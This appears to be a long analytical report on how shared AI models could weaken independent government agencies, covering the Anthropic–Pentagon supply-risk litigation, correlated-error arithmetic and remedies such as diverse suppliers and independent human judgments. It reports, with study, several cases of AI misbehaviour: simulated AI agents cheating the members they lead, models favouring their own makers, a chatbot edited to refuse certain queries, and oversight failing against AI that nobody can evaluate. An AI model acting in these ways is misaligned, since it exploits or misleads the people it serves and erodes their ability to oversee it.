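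Other work was harder to move. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic tools that the military was using in operations in Iran. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one of its partners switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Government agencies could change chatbots in days partly because another developer had already passed the same reviews. A government with only one approved supplier would have had to accept that supplier's terms or go without AI.

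### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Between those rulings, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation under the other law. MeriTalk explained in April that Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could keep working with other agencies.

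Then, on September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority emphasized that Anthropic builds its own restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that this does not require bad intent, and that the question was what Anthropic does, "not *why* Anthropic does it."

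The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues more broadly that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. A company that can withhold or alter an essential technology therefore creates a risk even if it would never sabotage anything. This is a reasonable worry about any supplier that an army cannot quickly replace, because soldiers in the middle of an operation have no time to argue about what a contract means.

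Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and objected that the majority's reading would make a contractor a security risk for openly enforcing a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had sided with Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. A company that fears the designation might agree to terms it believes are dangerous.

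Lin had rejected both the Pentagon's account of the facts and its reading of the law. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle, but the government produced no evidence that the company could access a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, one whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Lin concluded that officials had acted mainly to punish Anthropic for publicly criticizing them. She noted that the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

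The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Lin applied a law that covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary," a narrower term than "any person." Both courts can also be right about the facts, because they emphasized different kinds of influence. Lin's strongest finding was that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude after delivery, while the appeals court relied largely on the restrictions that Anthropic had trained into it beforehand.

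A developer's influence through training matters more when a government uses one model in many places, because the same training choices shape every copy. Every developer makes such choices, so if the Pentagon replaces Claude with a model from OpenAI or Google, it replaces one company's influence with another's. The Pentagon may prefer the new company's influence, but that influence would be no smaller. Whatever the designation did about the disagreement over warfare and surveillance, it could not remove this kind of risk from the government's AI systems.

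The government has not consistently treated Anthropic as a threat. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and that the White House budget office was preparing to let other agencies use it. The appeal is unsettled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November, a month after Anthropic asked for the rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

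## Which benefits of many centers would a shared AI weaken?

The Anthropic dispute showed that many agencies can come to depend on one supplier. What the public loses depends on why it wanted separate agencies. A town can suit its own residents while taking all its technical advice from outside, but it can't expose a neighbor's mistake if the same advice misled both towns.

### Fit to local wishes

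A small government suits its residents if its decisions follow their wishes, even if someone else works out the details. Lakewood, for example, bought its police patrols from the county but chose how many. A town could similarly tell a language model what residents want and have it draft the plan, while the next town gives the same model opposite instructions.

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) offers some evidence that one model can produce different answers for different places. The study used GPT-4o to simulate voters in referendums on 27 transportation plans, each combining a transit fare, a sales tax and a fee for drivers. One plan won all ten rounds in Houston, and a different plan won in Chicago. The simulated Houston voters were less favorable to taxes and more receptive to driver fees. The paper calls these findings preliminary. The difference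 may reflect the model's training text about Texans and taxes more than what Houston residents want, so a town that wants to follow its residents' wishes still has to ask them.

A town's instructions to the model also leave gaps. Suppose a town asks for a zoning ordinance that limits buildings to three stories but doesn't mention parking. The model will choose some number of parking spaces per apartment, and it will probably suggest a similar number to the next town that leaves parking out. Two towns whose residents would disagree about parking then end up with similar rules. How well an ordinance fits a town therefore depends on how much the town tells the model and whether someone there reads the draft closely enough to object.

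*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyzes mathematically what can happen when writers polish their work with AI. If everyone uses one fixed model, their styles can converge on a common norm. Retraining the shared model on what they write shifts that norm but doesn't make their styles any more different from one another. If each writer has a personal model that learns from that writer's work, their styles can stay different permanently. The paper concerns style and uses only synthetic simulations, but a town council's distinctive habits could disappear or survive in the same way.

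### Experiment and comparison

Centers can learn from one another only if they do different things. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to organizations. One term in the equation measures how much selection among groups improves average performance. It equals the covariance between performance and fitness, and this covariance is high when better groups have more influence on the next round.

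Suppose four towns recycle 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of their waste, and next year the worst town copies the best. The average rises from 35 to 42.5 percent. If a shared AI model had instead given all four towns the same program, which recycled 45 percent, the average would have been higher immediately. But the towns would no longer differ, so copying one another could improve nothing further, and nobody would have learned that 50 percent was possible.

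How much variety an AI removes seems to depend on when people use it. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some used the AI only to explain a metaphor they had already thought of. The metaphors were clearly more alike when the AI supplied the ideas. When it only helped explain them, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people working alone, although the explanations became more similar in style. Among people working alone, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers, but this difference was no longer detectable when the AI supplied the ideas.

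Independent raters gave higher ratings to the metaphors that used the AI's ideas, so each writer had a reason to use AI even though it reduced the group's variety. A city manager who gets a better plan by asking a model for ideas would have the same incentive. The researchers also used AI to simulate the participants based on their real backgrounds, but the best simulation had only about 75 percent of the diversity of people working alone. A government that lost its variety of ideas probably couldn't recover it by asking a model to imagine different citizens.

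Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated a problem closer to public policy than writing metaphors is, in which the value of one decision depends on others. For example, higher parking prices may help a town only if buses run often, and frequent buses may be worth their cost only if parking is expensive. A town that changes one policy at a time may stop because each change alone makes matters worse, even though making both would help. The simulated researchers could change one of their own decisions, copy a more successful neighbor or ask an AI.

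In a simulated research community, an AI that gave everyone the same advice helped only when the part of the problem it handled was largely separate from the rest and the researchers used it in moderation. Otherwise the community settled too early on similar strategies and did worse in the long run. Having the AI choose at random among several good recommendations helped only under those same conditions, but fitting the advice to each researcher's situation helped under a much wider range of conditions. Towns that share a model might therefore keep more of the benefit of experiment if each describes its own circumstances in detail, though the simulation leaves out the politics that would decide whether they do.

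*Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) compared groups on a creative task over time. AI agents did better than people at first, but their output became less varied. Groups that mixed people and AI agents started lower, gradually improved, and kept a better balance between quality and variety. An agency that judged AI by its first year's results might miss these later changes.

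Independent searchers may agree because the evidence supports one answer, so convergence is not always a loss, as *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points out. If forty cities all stop installing lead pipes, for example, their agreement is not a problem. The paper suggests watching for a decline in new ideas while important uncertainty remains. It also proposes an experiment that gives some groups a common source of AI suggestions early on and later puts everyone on the same system. If the early users are slower than the other groups to resume independent search when the task rewards it, the shared source has done lasting damage.

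A shared AI can also make it easier to compare policies. *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis* (2026) describes a system that reads cities' climate plans so planners can find cities with similar policies and see which actions their own plan lacks. The paper suggests that small cities may gain at least as much from it as large ones. The tool is useful because cities differ, so if every city adds whatever its peers already have, planners will learn less from it each year.

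### Three departments and one AI

Error detection loses more than the other benefits when centers share a blind spot. Suppose a state's health, fire and licensing departments all inspect nursing homes, and any one of them can close a dangerous home. Each misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, each department misses 100 out of 1,000 dangerous homes, but only one home escapes all three.

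Now suppose all three departments send their records to one AI and accept its verdict, and the AI misses only 2 percent. Each department overlooks 20 homes instead of 100, a fivefold improvement. But all three overlook the same 20 homes, so no department catches another's mistakes, and the system as a whole misses twenty times as many homes as before.

This comparison assumes that the human misses had no common cause and that the centers share all of the AI's misses. The table uses the beta-factor model to vary both assumptions.

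| Who decides | Each department misses | Share of misses with a common cause | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 10% | none | 0.10% |
| Human staff | 10% | a tenth | 1.07% |
| Human staff | 10% | a fifth | 2.05% |
| One AI, whose verdict all accept | 2% | all | 2.00% |
| Staff aided by AI | 2% | half | 1.00% |
| Staff aided by AI | 2% | one in twenty | 0.10% |

If only one in twenty of the AI-aided misses is shared, perhaps because each department still inspects homes in its own way, the public is about as safe as it was with independent human staff. If a fifth of the human misses already had a common cause, such as owners who clean up before announced visits, the departments together missed about 2 percent of dangerous homes before AI arrived, so the shared AI makes the public no worse off.

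In most rows, shared causes produce nearly all the joint failures, so it is useful to compare the rates of shared misses before and after AI. If a tenth of the human misses were shared, which Jones gave as typical of engineering systems, the AI-aided departments would fail together as often as they did before AI when a little over half of their misses are shared.

Buying from rival developers might bring the departments close to that point. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 among three leading models. At a miss rate of 2 percent, that correlation implies that all three departments would overlook about 11 of the 1,000 homes. That is many more than three independent departments would all overlook, but about the same as for three human departments that share a tenth of their misses. The correlation comes from a different task, so the figure is only illustrative.

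The departments would also lose their way of discovering their own mistakes, which Landau would have recognized as the more serious loss. When they work independently, their verdicts differ on about 270 of the 1,000 homes. The licensing department overlooks 100, and for 99 of them another department's finding reveals the mistake. It can then look for a pattern and retrain its inspectors. When all three accept one AI's verdict, they never disagree. They overlook the same 20 homes and learn of none unless a death or a whistleblower brings one to light.

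If three towns instead each inspect only the homes within their own limits, no resident has a backup even before the towns share an AI. Sharing one cuts each resident's risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the towns lose only the chance to compare their results. Most local services are closer to this case than to that of the three departments.

A shared AI could weaken towns' ability to help each other in an emergency. Suppose fifty towns each decide whether to evacuate before a storm. If each town decides independently and is wrong one time in ten, about five need help in a typical storm, and the other 45 can send buses. If all follow one AI that is wrong one time in fifty, no town needs help in most storms, but in about one storm in fifty, all the towns need it at once. Towns already use the same national weather forecasts, so they have less independence to lose than this example assumes.

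A single agency can create the same problem internally by using several AI agents to check one another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can fail at the same time on the same inputs. If three departments each replaced a team of inspectors with a team of agents built on the same model, every home could receive dozens of reviews that amount to roughly one independent judgment.

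### Rivals with the same adviser

Madison wanted each department of government to have a will of its own and the means to resist the others. Sharing an AI model does not necessarily remove either. Suppose a governor and a legislature disagree about the state budget, and each uses a copy of the same model to look for weaknesses in the other's figures. A human accountant could hardly work for both sides, but information given to one copy need not reach the other. If each copy serves its own user faithfully, both sides can argue better. Both may miss an error that the model fails to detect, but each still has a motive to check the other's work.

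Mutual checking fails if the model favors the same interest in both offices. The political boss achieved this by controlling nominations, and a supplier could achieve some of it by changing a model that both offices use. A national boss would have had to win too many separate offices, but a supplier can sell to the Senate, the White House and fifty governors without winning an election. The officials who rely on its product may not know that it influences them.

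Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found a mild form of this bias. They asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favorably each answer treated the company involved. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker more favorably than other companies. The study found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (always defending its maker and always condemning the others), xAI's models scored 0.15.

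A bias of this size is hard to notice in ordinary use, and the researchers needed a large statistical test to find it. Human officials have biases too, but theirs vary from person to person. If a Senate committee investigating a supplier, an auditor reviewing its contract and an agency considering renewing it all used the same biased model, all three could become slightly more lenient.

The study's evidence doesn't show whether the companies intended the bias, but it cites one deliberate change at xAI. Igor Babuschkin, the company's head of engineering, confirmed an edit to the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok that made it refuse queries if they turned up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One such edit can affect every office that uses the chatbot. Protecting a company's reputation is a much narrower aim than running a city, though, and none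 of this shows that a supplier has steered a government decision.

Customers can also leave a supplier, as voters eventually left Tweed, but their threat to leave is weak if leaving takes many months. Most federal offices replaced their Claude chatbots quickly, but Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. They cited reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems, and traced this dependence to decades of privatizing military technology.

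A government could also act as the boss. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term covers only the Pentagon's own contracts, but states and cities buy from the same developers. If a president could make a developer change how it trains its models, the change might also affect the models used by governors who are suing the president's administration.

Even an AI that perfectly followed every office's instructions could weaken checks that depend on people sometimes refusing instructions. A sheriff who unlawfully jails a newspaper editor needs deputies to guard the cell. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. It adds that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to examine what agencies do with AI, and that suppliers often cannot examine it because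 their contracts forbid them to keep any data. An obedient AI therefore protects each office's independence but gives its head more power.

### When AI agents run the centers

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) studies AI agents that act as centers themselves. It begins with a mathematical model in which agents may stay alone or join a group led by a center. The members of each group split a fixed fee of 1 per round equally. Each member also loses 0.6 per round for giving up control of its own decisions. The center can cheat any member by taking another 0.4 from it each round. Members can leave only after every fifth round.

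An agent alone pays the full fee of 1. In a group of two, each member pays half the fee plus 0.6, or 1.1, which is more than it would pay alone. In a group of three, each member pays a third of the fee plus 0.6, or about 0.93, so three is the smallest group worth joining.

The threat of leaving also deters the center from cheating only up to a certain group size. Cheating one member for five rounds earns the center about 1.96, after allowing for a 1 percent chance in each round that the game ends. If the member then leaves for good, everyone left in the group pays a larger share of the fee. In a group of seven, the center loses about 2.26 from this over the rest of the game, which is more than it gained by cheating. In a group of eight, it loses only about 1.70, so it comes out ahead. Larger groups are cheaper for their members, but the center loses less when one member leaves.

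Thirty agents can therefore all belong to honest groups only if there are five to ten centers. The Ostroms explained why different services need governments of different sizes. This model adds a reason to have many centers that would apply even if there were only one service. Its upper limit on the size of an honest group assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves and that no court, election or damaged reputation restrains the center, so the limit could be different where either assumption fails.

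The researchers then ran ten simulated societies of 30 agents each, using GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Five societies began with everyone under a single center and five with everyone alone. Each ran for 20 periods of five rounds. The researchers called a period polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. Every society had at least one polycentric period, and 117 of the 200 periods were polycentric, but the groups kept growing, cheating, losing members and re-forming. Some reached 14 members.

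Centers often cheated their members even when there were several centers. After the first period, members were cheated 53 percent of the time in the societies that began with one center and 42 percent of the time in the others. In the first kind of society, the centers took 104 percent of the total gains from cooperation, so their members as a whole did worse than if they had stayed alone. In the second kind, the centers took 92 percent. Cheated members always left at the next opportunity, but new or returning members often replaced them, so leaving punished the centers less than it would in the mathematics.

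GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, also faced the same 1,988 decisions about cheating as Luna. Sol chose to start cheating at least one more member 42 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Luna. The two models were almost equally likely to choose to become centers. When Sol cheated and Luna did not, Luna's explanations stressed the higher fees that would follow a departure, while Sol's stressed that others would fill the vacancy. These stated reasons may not be what caused the models' choices.

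The paper distinguishes between structural polycentricity, which means having many centers, and behavioral diversity, which means that the centers act differently in similar situations. This is close to the distinction between formal and effective independence. Every center in these societies ran on Luna, but the experiment does not measure how alike the centers were. A member who left a dishonest center for another would have found the same model in charge. This may have made leaving less effective, but there were no mixed-model societies for comparison.

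The study is even weaker evidence about human institutions. The researchers instructed every agent to maximize its own payoff, the only penalty for cheating was losing members, and the game had no laws, voters or friendships. Human officials are sometimes selfish, but they rarely face rules this simple. The paper cites an experiment with Chilean fishers, who often formed one large group when monitoring was cheap and many smaller groups when there was no monitoring. This result fits the idea that large groups need some way to check on their leaders, but it does not confirm the model's exact limits.

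### Expertise for weak centers

A center gains little from independence if it cannot form its own judgment. The two villages near Chicago that Ostrom and Whitaker studied had to rely on the county sheriff for investigations and laboratory work. Caputo describes a similar weakness in federal regulation. An advocacy campaign may send an agency a million form letters about a proposed rule, but the agency's lawyers will concentrate on the industry's detailed technical submissions, because these show what the industry is likely to argue in court. Ordinary citizens may lack the expertise to take part even though they can read everything online.

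A village could use a good model to check the sheriff's conclusions, and a small advocacy group could use one to test an industry's claims about what a rule would cost. But Caputo also sees a danger that companies may get better AI than the agencies that regulate them. The outcome depends partly on how quickly governments buy AI, so the pressure on agencies to adopt it has some justification.

Suppose a county health department misses 10 percent of dangerous restaurants, and two towns with no inspectors of their own repeat whatever the county concludes. All three governments then miss the same 10 percent. If they switch to a shared AI that misses 2 percent, they catch more dangerous restaurants and lose no independent judgment, because the towns were already copying the county. But the towns now depend on a company instead of the county, and their residents can vote in county elections but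 have no vote in how the company is run. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues for publicly provided AI so that governments and citizens have capabilities that companies do not control.

### Governments that need fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because they need them. Workers pay taxes, soldiers and police keep the government secure, and officials carry out its laws, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than elections. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work, including much of the policing and administration, other governments might come to resemble these states, even without sharing a model.

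The paper gives reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and government would correct one another. Their influence on each other can do harm as easily as good, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public opinion. Fixing a problem in one of them can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid an income to everyone who had lost work, people would depend on the government for their income, and the government would no longer need them. The reasons for replacing people with AI also apply in every part of society at once.

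The paper is mainly about national governments, but the last point matters for local ones too. Even if every county bought its AI from a different developer, they could all dismiss their caseworkers because AI is cheaper. Having a variety of suppliers would not remove this common cause of failure. If data centers came to pay most of a rural county's taxes, the county board would also have less reason to worry about dissatisfied residents moving away, and Tiebout's argument relies on that worry.

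Elections probably matter more than the argument implies. Retired people do little paid work and seldom serve in armies, yet democratic governments listen closely to them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that rulers respect elections only while they need the public's cooperation. That may be true of some rulers, but nobody can test it yet because no government has managed without that cooperation.

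*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind assume technology will progress without interruption. Having many independent governments would cause some interruptions, since some would adopt AI slowly or refuse it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push such holdouts aside. This is plausible for companies and perhaps for armies, but less so for local government, since a school district that keeps its human teachers does not go bankrupt when a neighboring district replaces its own.

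Officials may also keep their jobs but hand over their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, distinguishes deferring to an AI from being disempowered by it. Deference can be harmless, but it does harm if it distorts people's picture of reality or replaces their own values. A caseworker can accept a model's arithmetic without losing anything important. But if the model's advice gradually leads caseworkers to value speed over hearing a family's side, it has replaced one of their own values, and if they all use the same model, that value may weaken in every county.

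### Checks that need the same skill

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains how separate checks could fail together even if each kept its human staff. Theories of government assume that those who govern and those who oversee them have roughly comparable minds. Central bankers know more about money than legislators do, but the gap is limited. They publish their reasoning, testify before legislators, and can lose their jobs. These checks are partly independent, because a legislature with its own economists to measure inflation can hold even a secretive bank to account.

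Rost then imagines an AI far more capable than any person or institution, with legal authority over a limited field such as checking compliance with treaties. Overseers could not follow its published reasoning, evaluate its testimony or tell when it deserved a penalty. These checks would weaken together because each needs overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves. A city council, a court and an auditor would all have this problem, and adding a fourth overseer of the same kind would not help.

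No such AI governs anything today, and Rost does not predict one, but weaker versions of the problem already exist. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, even though its owner kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. Rost calls this kind of problem opacity, and disclosure or better tools could reduce it. Rost distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even if they saw all of it.

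Rost also considers the objection that the argument is circular, since it applies standards from democratic theory to an AI defined as beyond human understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so not everything fails them. That is true, but an AI that nobody can evaluate will fail any test that requires people to evaluate it. The argument is more useful as a warning about gradual change, because overseers might lose their ability to judge some decisions long before others.

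Checking an answer often takes less skill than finding it. A clerk who couldn't design a bus timetable can still see when one sends a driver to two places at once. It is harder to check whether a new highway was worth building, because that depends on what would have happened without it. A government might therefore keep effective oversight of an AI's timetables but lose effective oversight of its highway plans.

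Rost assumes a single AI and suggests that several with different goals might check one another. For this to work, the AIs would have to make different mistakes, and people would need a way to decide which was right when the AIs disagreed.

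## How could centers use AI and keep independent judgment?

One AI can check another only if the two make different mistakes, and agencies that each buy the best product they can find will rarely end up with AIs that do. Officials can try to make sure the agencies' AIs differ in this way, or they can keep human judgment as the check. Every method has drawbacks, and often the agency that would bear them is not the one that would benefit.

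### Models from different developers

The simplest remedy is for agencies that check one another to buy AI models from different developers. This makes their judgments independent only to the extent that the models make different errors, and leading models make many of the same ones.

Salako and Strigini describe stricter methods from software engineering. A manager who wants two versions of a program to fail differently can require different designs or development methods, and a buyer of ready-made components can ask for assurance that they share no parts. Similarly, a city could ask whether two AI products run on the same underlying model, then test both on its closed cases to see whether they fail on the same ones.

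Such a test may favor a model that no agency would choose for itself. Suppose two departments inspect the same nursing homes, and each uses a leading model that misses 2 percent of the dangerous ones. At the correlation that Hossain and colleagues found among leading models, both departments would miss about 11 of every 1,000 dangerous homes. If one department switched to a smaller model that misses 5 percent, but whose errors are only slightly correlated with the leading model's (0.07 in the same study), both would miss only about 3. The public would be safer, but the department with the smaller model would miss 50 homes instead of 20, and few directors would volunteer to answer for that. The department could run both models and inspect any home that either one flags, but it would then spend more on false alarms.

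### Training models not to fail together

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether someone with a single set of data can train several models, each accurate by itself, that seldom all fail on the same case. The task is much simpler than a chatbot's. Each model learns from examples to answer yes or no, as in deciding whether to approve a loan, and every case has one right answer. They compare the chance that all the models get a given case wrong with the chance for models that each learned from separate data. If each of three models trained on separate data has a one in twenty chance of getting a case wrong, the chance that all three do is one in 8,000.

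A model can get a case wrong because its training data lacked the examples needed to learn the right answer. Other errors arise because training usually involves random choices, some of which lead to worse rules than others. Retraining on the same data may fix errors caused by those choices, but not errors caused by missing examples.

Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group whose members look risky on paper but reliably repay. A file of 1,000 past loans has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on that file may then reject all of the group's applicants. With 5,000 loans, the chance falls below 1 percent, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more loans. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method avoids the need for more data. They conclude that training cannot, in general, make models independent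 when the information they need is missing.

Their main positive result concerns replicable training procedures. If such a procedure runs with the same random choices on two different samples from the same population, the two resulting models will nearly always agree about any given case. Whether a model gets that case right then depends mostly on the random choices, which a developer can make afresh for each model. Let *q* be the chance that one model gets the case wrong, which must be below one half, and *r* the greatest chance that two samples lead to different answers. Then *k* models trained on the same data with fresh random choices all get the case wrong with probability at most (2*q* + √*r*)^*k*.

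The 2*q* term caps the share of random choices that lead to the wrong answer on most samples. The √*r* term allows for the actual sample being somewhat unusual, and the bound can fail for at most a fraction √*r* of samples. With *q* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.01, for at least nine samples in ten, three models all fail on the case at most 0.8 percent of the time. This bound is much weaker than one in 8,000, but each additional model cuts it to a fifth of its previous value.

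Replicable training needs a lot of data, so for most purposes the paper recommends the simpler method of splitting the data and training each model on its own part. The models' errors on any case are then independent, but each model learns from fewer examples. Using an earlier result, Cohen and colleagues show that two models trained on separate halves can still have a better guarantee against joint failure than one model trained on all the data and used twice. That result assumes that at least one rule the models could learn is perfectly accurate.

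Most cities would adapt a model that a developer had already trained rather than train their own, and an appendix to the paper shows how this limits the remedy. Suppose a base model has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that makes every version adapted from it fail on some kind of case. The chance that three agencies all fail is then 10 percent if they adapt the same base, but 0.1 percent if they adapt three bases with independent flaws. Adapting the shared base again will not generally remove the flaw.

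The paper's results are theorems about yes-or-no answers, so they do not show how well the method would work for drafting ordinances. The companies that train language models would also have to use the method, which could mean selling each customer a slightly less accurate product. They have little reason to do this unless many agencies ask for it together.

### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

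Agencies that use the same model can still keep their staff's judgments separate from it. Usually, the AI recommends a decision and an official accepts or rejects it, so the official may repeat the AI's mistake. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines an alternative in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the decision stands; otherwise, another person, also working without AI advice, breaks the tie.

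The researchers used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The alternative was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. They calculated its results by combining decisions people had already made alone, so the study does not show how the procedure would work in a busy office.

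The advantage came entirely from the 77 percent of cases in which the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while tiebreakers who had not seen the advice reached the same answer 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, using a tiebreaker did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice and 17 points worse than people working alone. Tiebreakers agreed with the mistaken AI in 53 percent of disagreements, which suggests that the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

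Suppose the three departments that inspect the same nursing homes share an AI that misses 2 percent of dangerous homes. Each inspector misses 10 percent, and the inspectors' misses are independent of one another except on homes the AI also misses. The table gives the results for 1,000 dangerous homes.

| How each department decides | Homes each department misses | Homes all three miss |
|---|---|---|
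| It accepts the shared AI's verdict | 20 | 20 |
| Inspector, AI and tiebreaker, if inspectors find the AI's missed homes no harder than others | 14 | 0.1 |
| Inspector, AI and tiebreaker, if inspectors miss half of the homes the AI misses | 23 | 8 |

In the second row, the departments regain nearly all their effective independence, although they still use the same AI. The third row is closer to what Berger and colleagues found. In that case, a director who looked only at one department's record would drop the inspectors, because the AI alone misses 20 homes instead of 23. If all three directors did so, the number of homes that all three departments miss would rise from 8 to 20.

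The procedure also saves less labor than agencies might hope. A person still judges every case, and 20 to 49 percent of cases needed a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. The researchers suggest reserving senior staff for this role. They also found that the method can fail when people are poor at the task. Unaided participants spotted fake hotel reviews only 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance, and in some comparisons on that task people did better with advice and explanations from an AI.

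A simpler version lets the same official record a judgment, see the AI's answer and then revise. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested this with pathology experts. On average, their final estimates moved about halfway from their first estimates to the AI's, and they moved further under time pressure. An agency that uses this method should keep the first answers and compare those with other agencies', since only the first answers are made without the AI.

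Committing to an answer can also make people stubborn. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes an experiment in which veterinary radiologists reading X-rays were less likely to agree with an AI if they answered first, whether its advice was accurate or not. The paper's review concludes that the effect of answering before or after seeing the advice is not entirely clear. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found a similar trade-off when people checked an AI's work in steps. This could help when the AI's advice was misleading, but it could also lead people to rely on the AI too little.

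The AI also needs to work without seeing the official's answer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose cases without AI, before an AI gave its opinion, or after it. In the two AI groups, the AI then wrote a synthesis of both views. Average accuracy was 75 percent without AI, 82 percent for clinicians who went first and 85 percent for those who went second. The last two figures did not differ significantly, so forming a judgment first lowered accuracy little, if at all.

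But when the AI gave its diagnoses after the clinician, it often repeated the clinician's answer, although its instructions told it to reason independently. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48 percent of the sampled cases where the AI went second, compared with 3 percent where it went first. If a caseworker includes an opinion in the question, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the opinion is right.

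### Staff who can work without AI

Tiebreakers and first judgments are useful only if staff can still do the work unaided. The best-known evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that may become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers found such growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted procedures in the three months before their centers adopted AI, and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) questions this evidence because the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and because the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

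A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one sizable polyp in 28.3 percent of procedures before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while using AI but kept no significant gain afterward.

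The Norwegian result is reassuring but inconclusive. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. In both studies, the tool points out suspicious spots while the doctor continues to search. An official who mainly approves a model's drafts gets much less practice than these doctors.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied people who could get the whole answer from an AI. In one experiment, they randomly assigned 667 people to solve fraction problems with or without a chatbot, then removed the chatbot without warning. Among people who passed an attention check and could do basic fractions, those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three problems, compared with 77 percent for the others. The gap was larger in an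 earlier experiment (57 percent against 74), but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated it.

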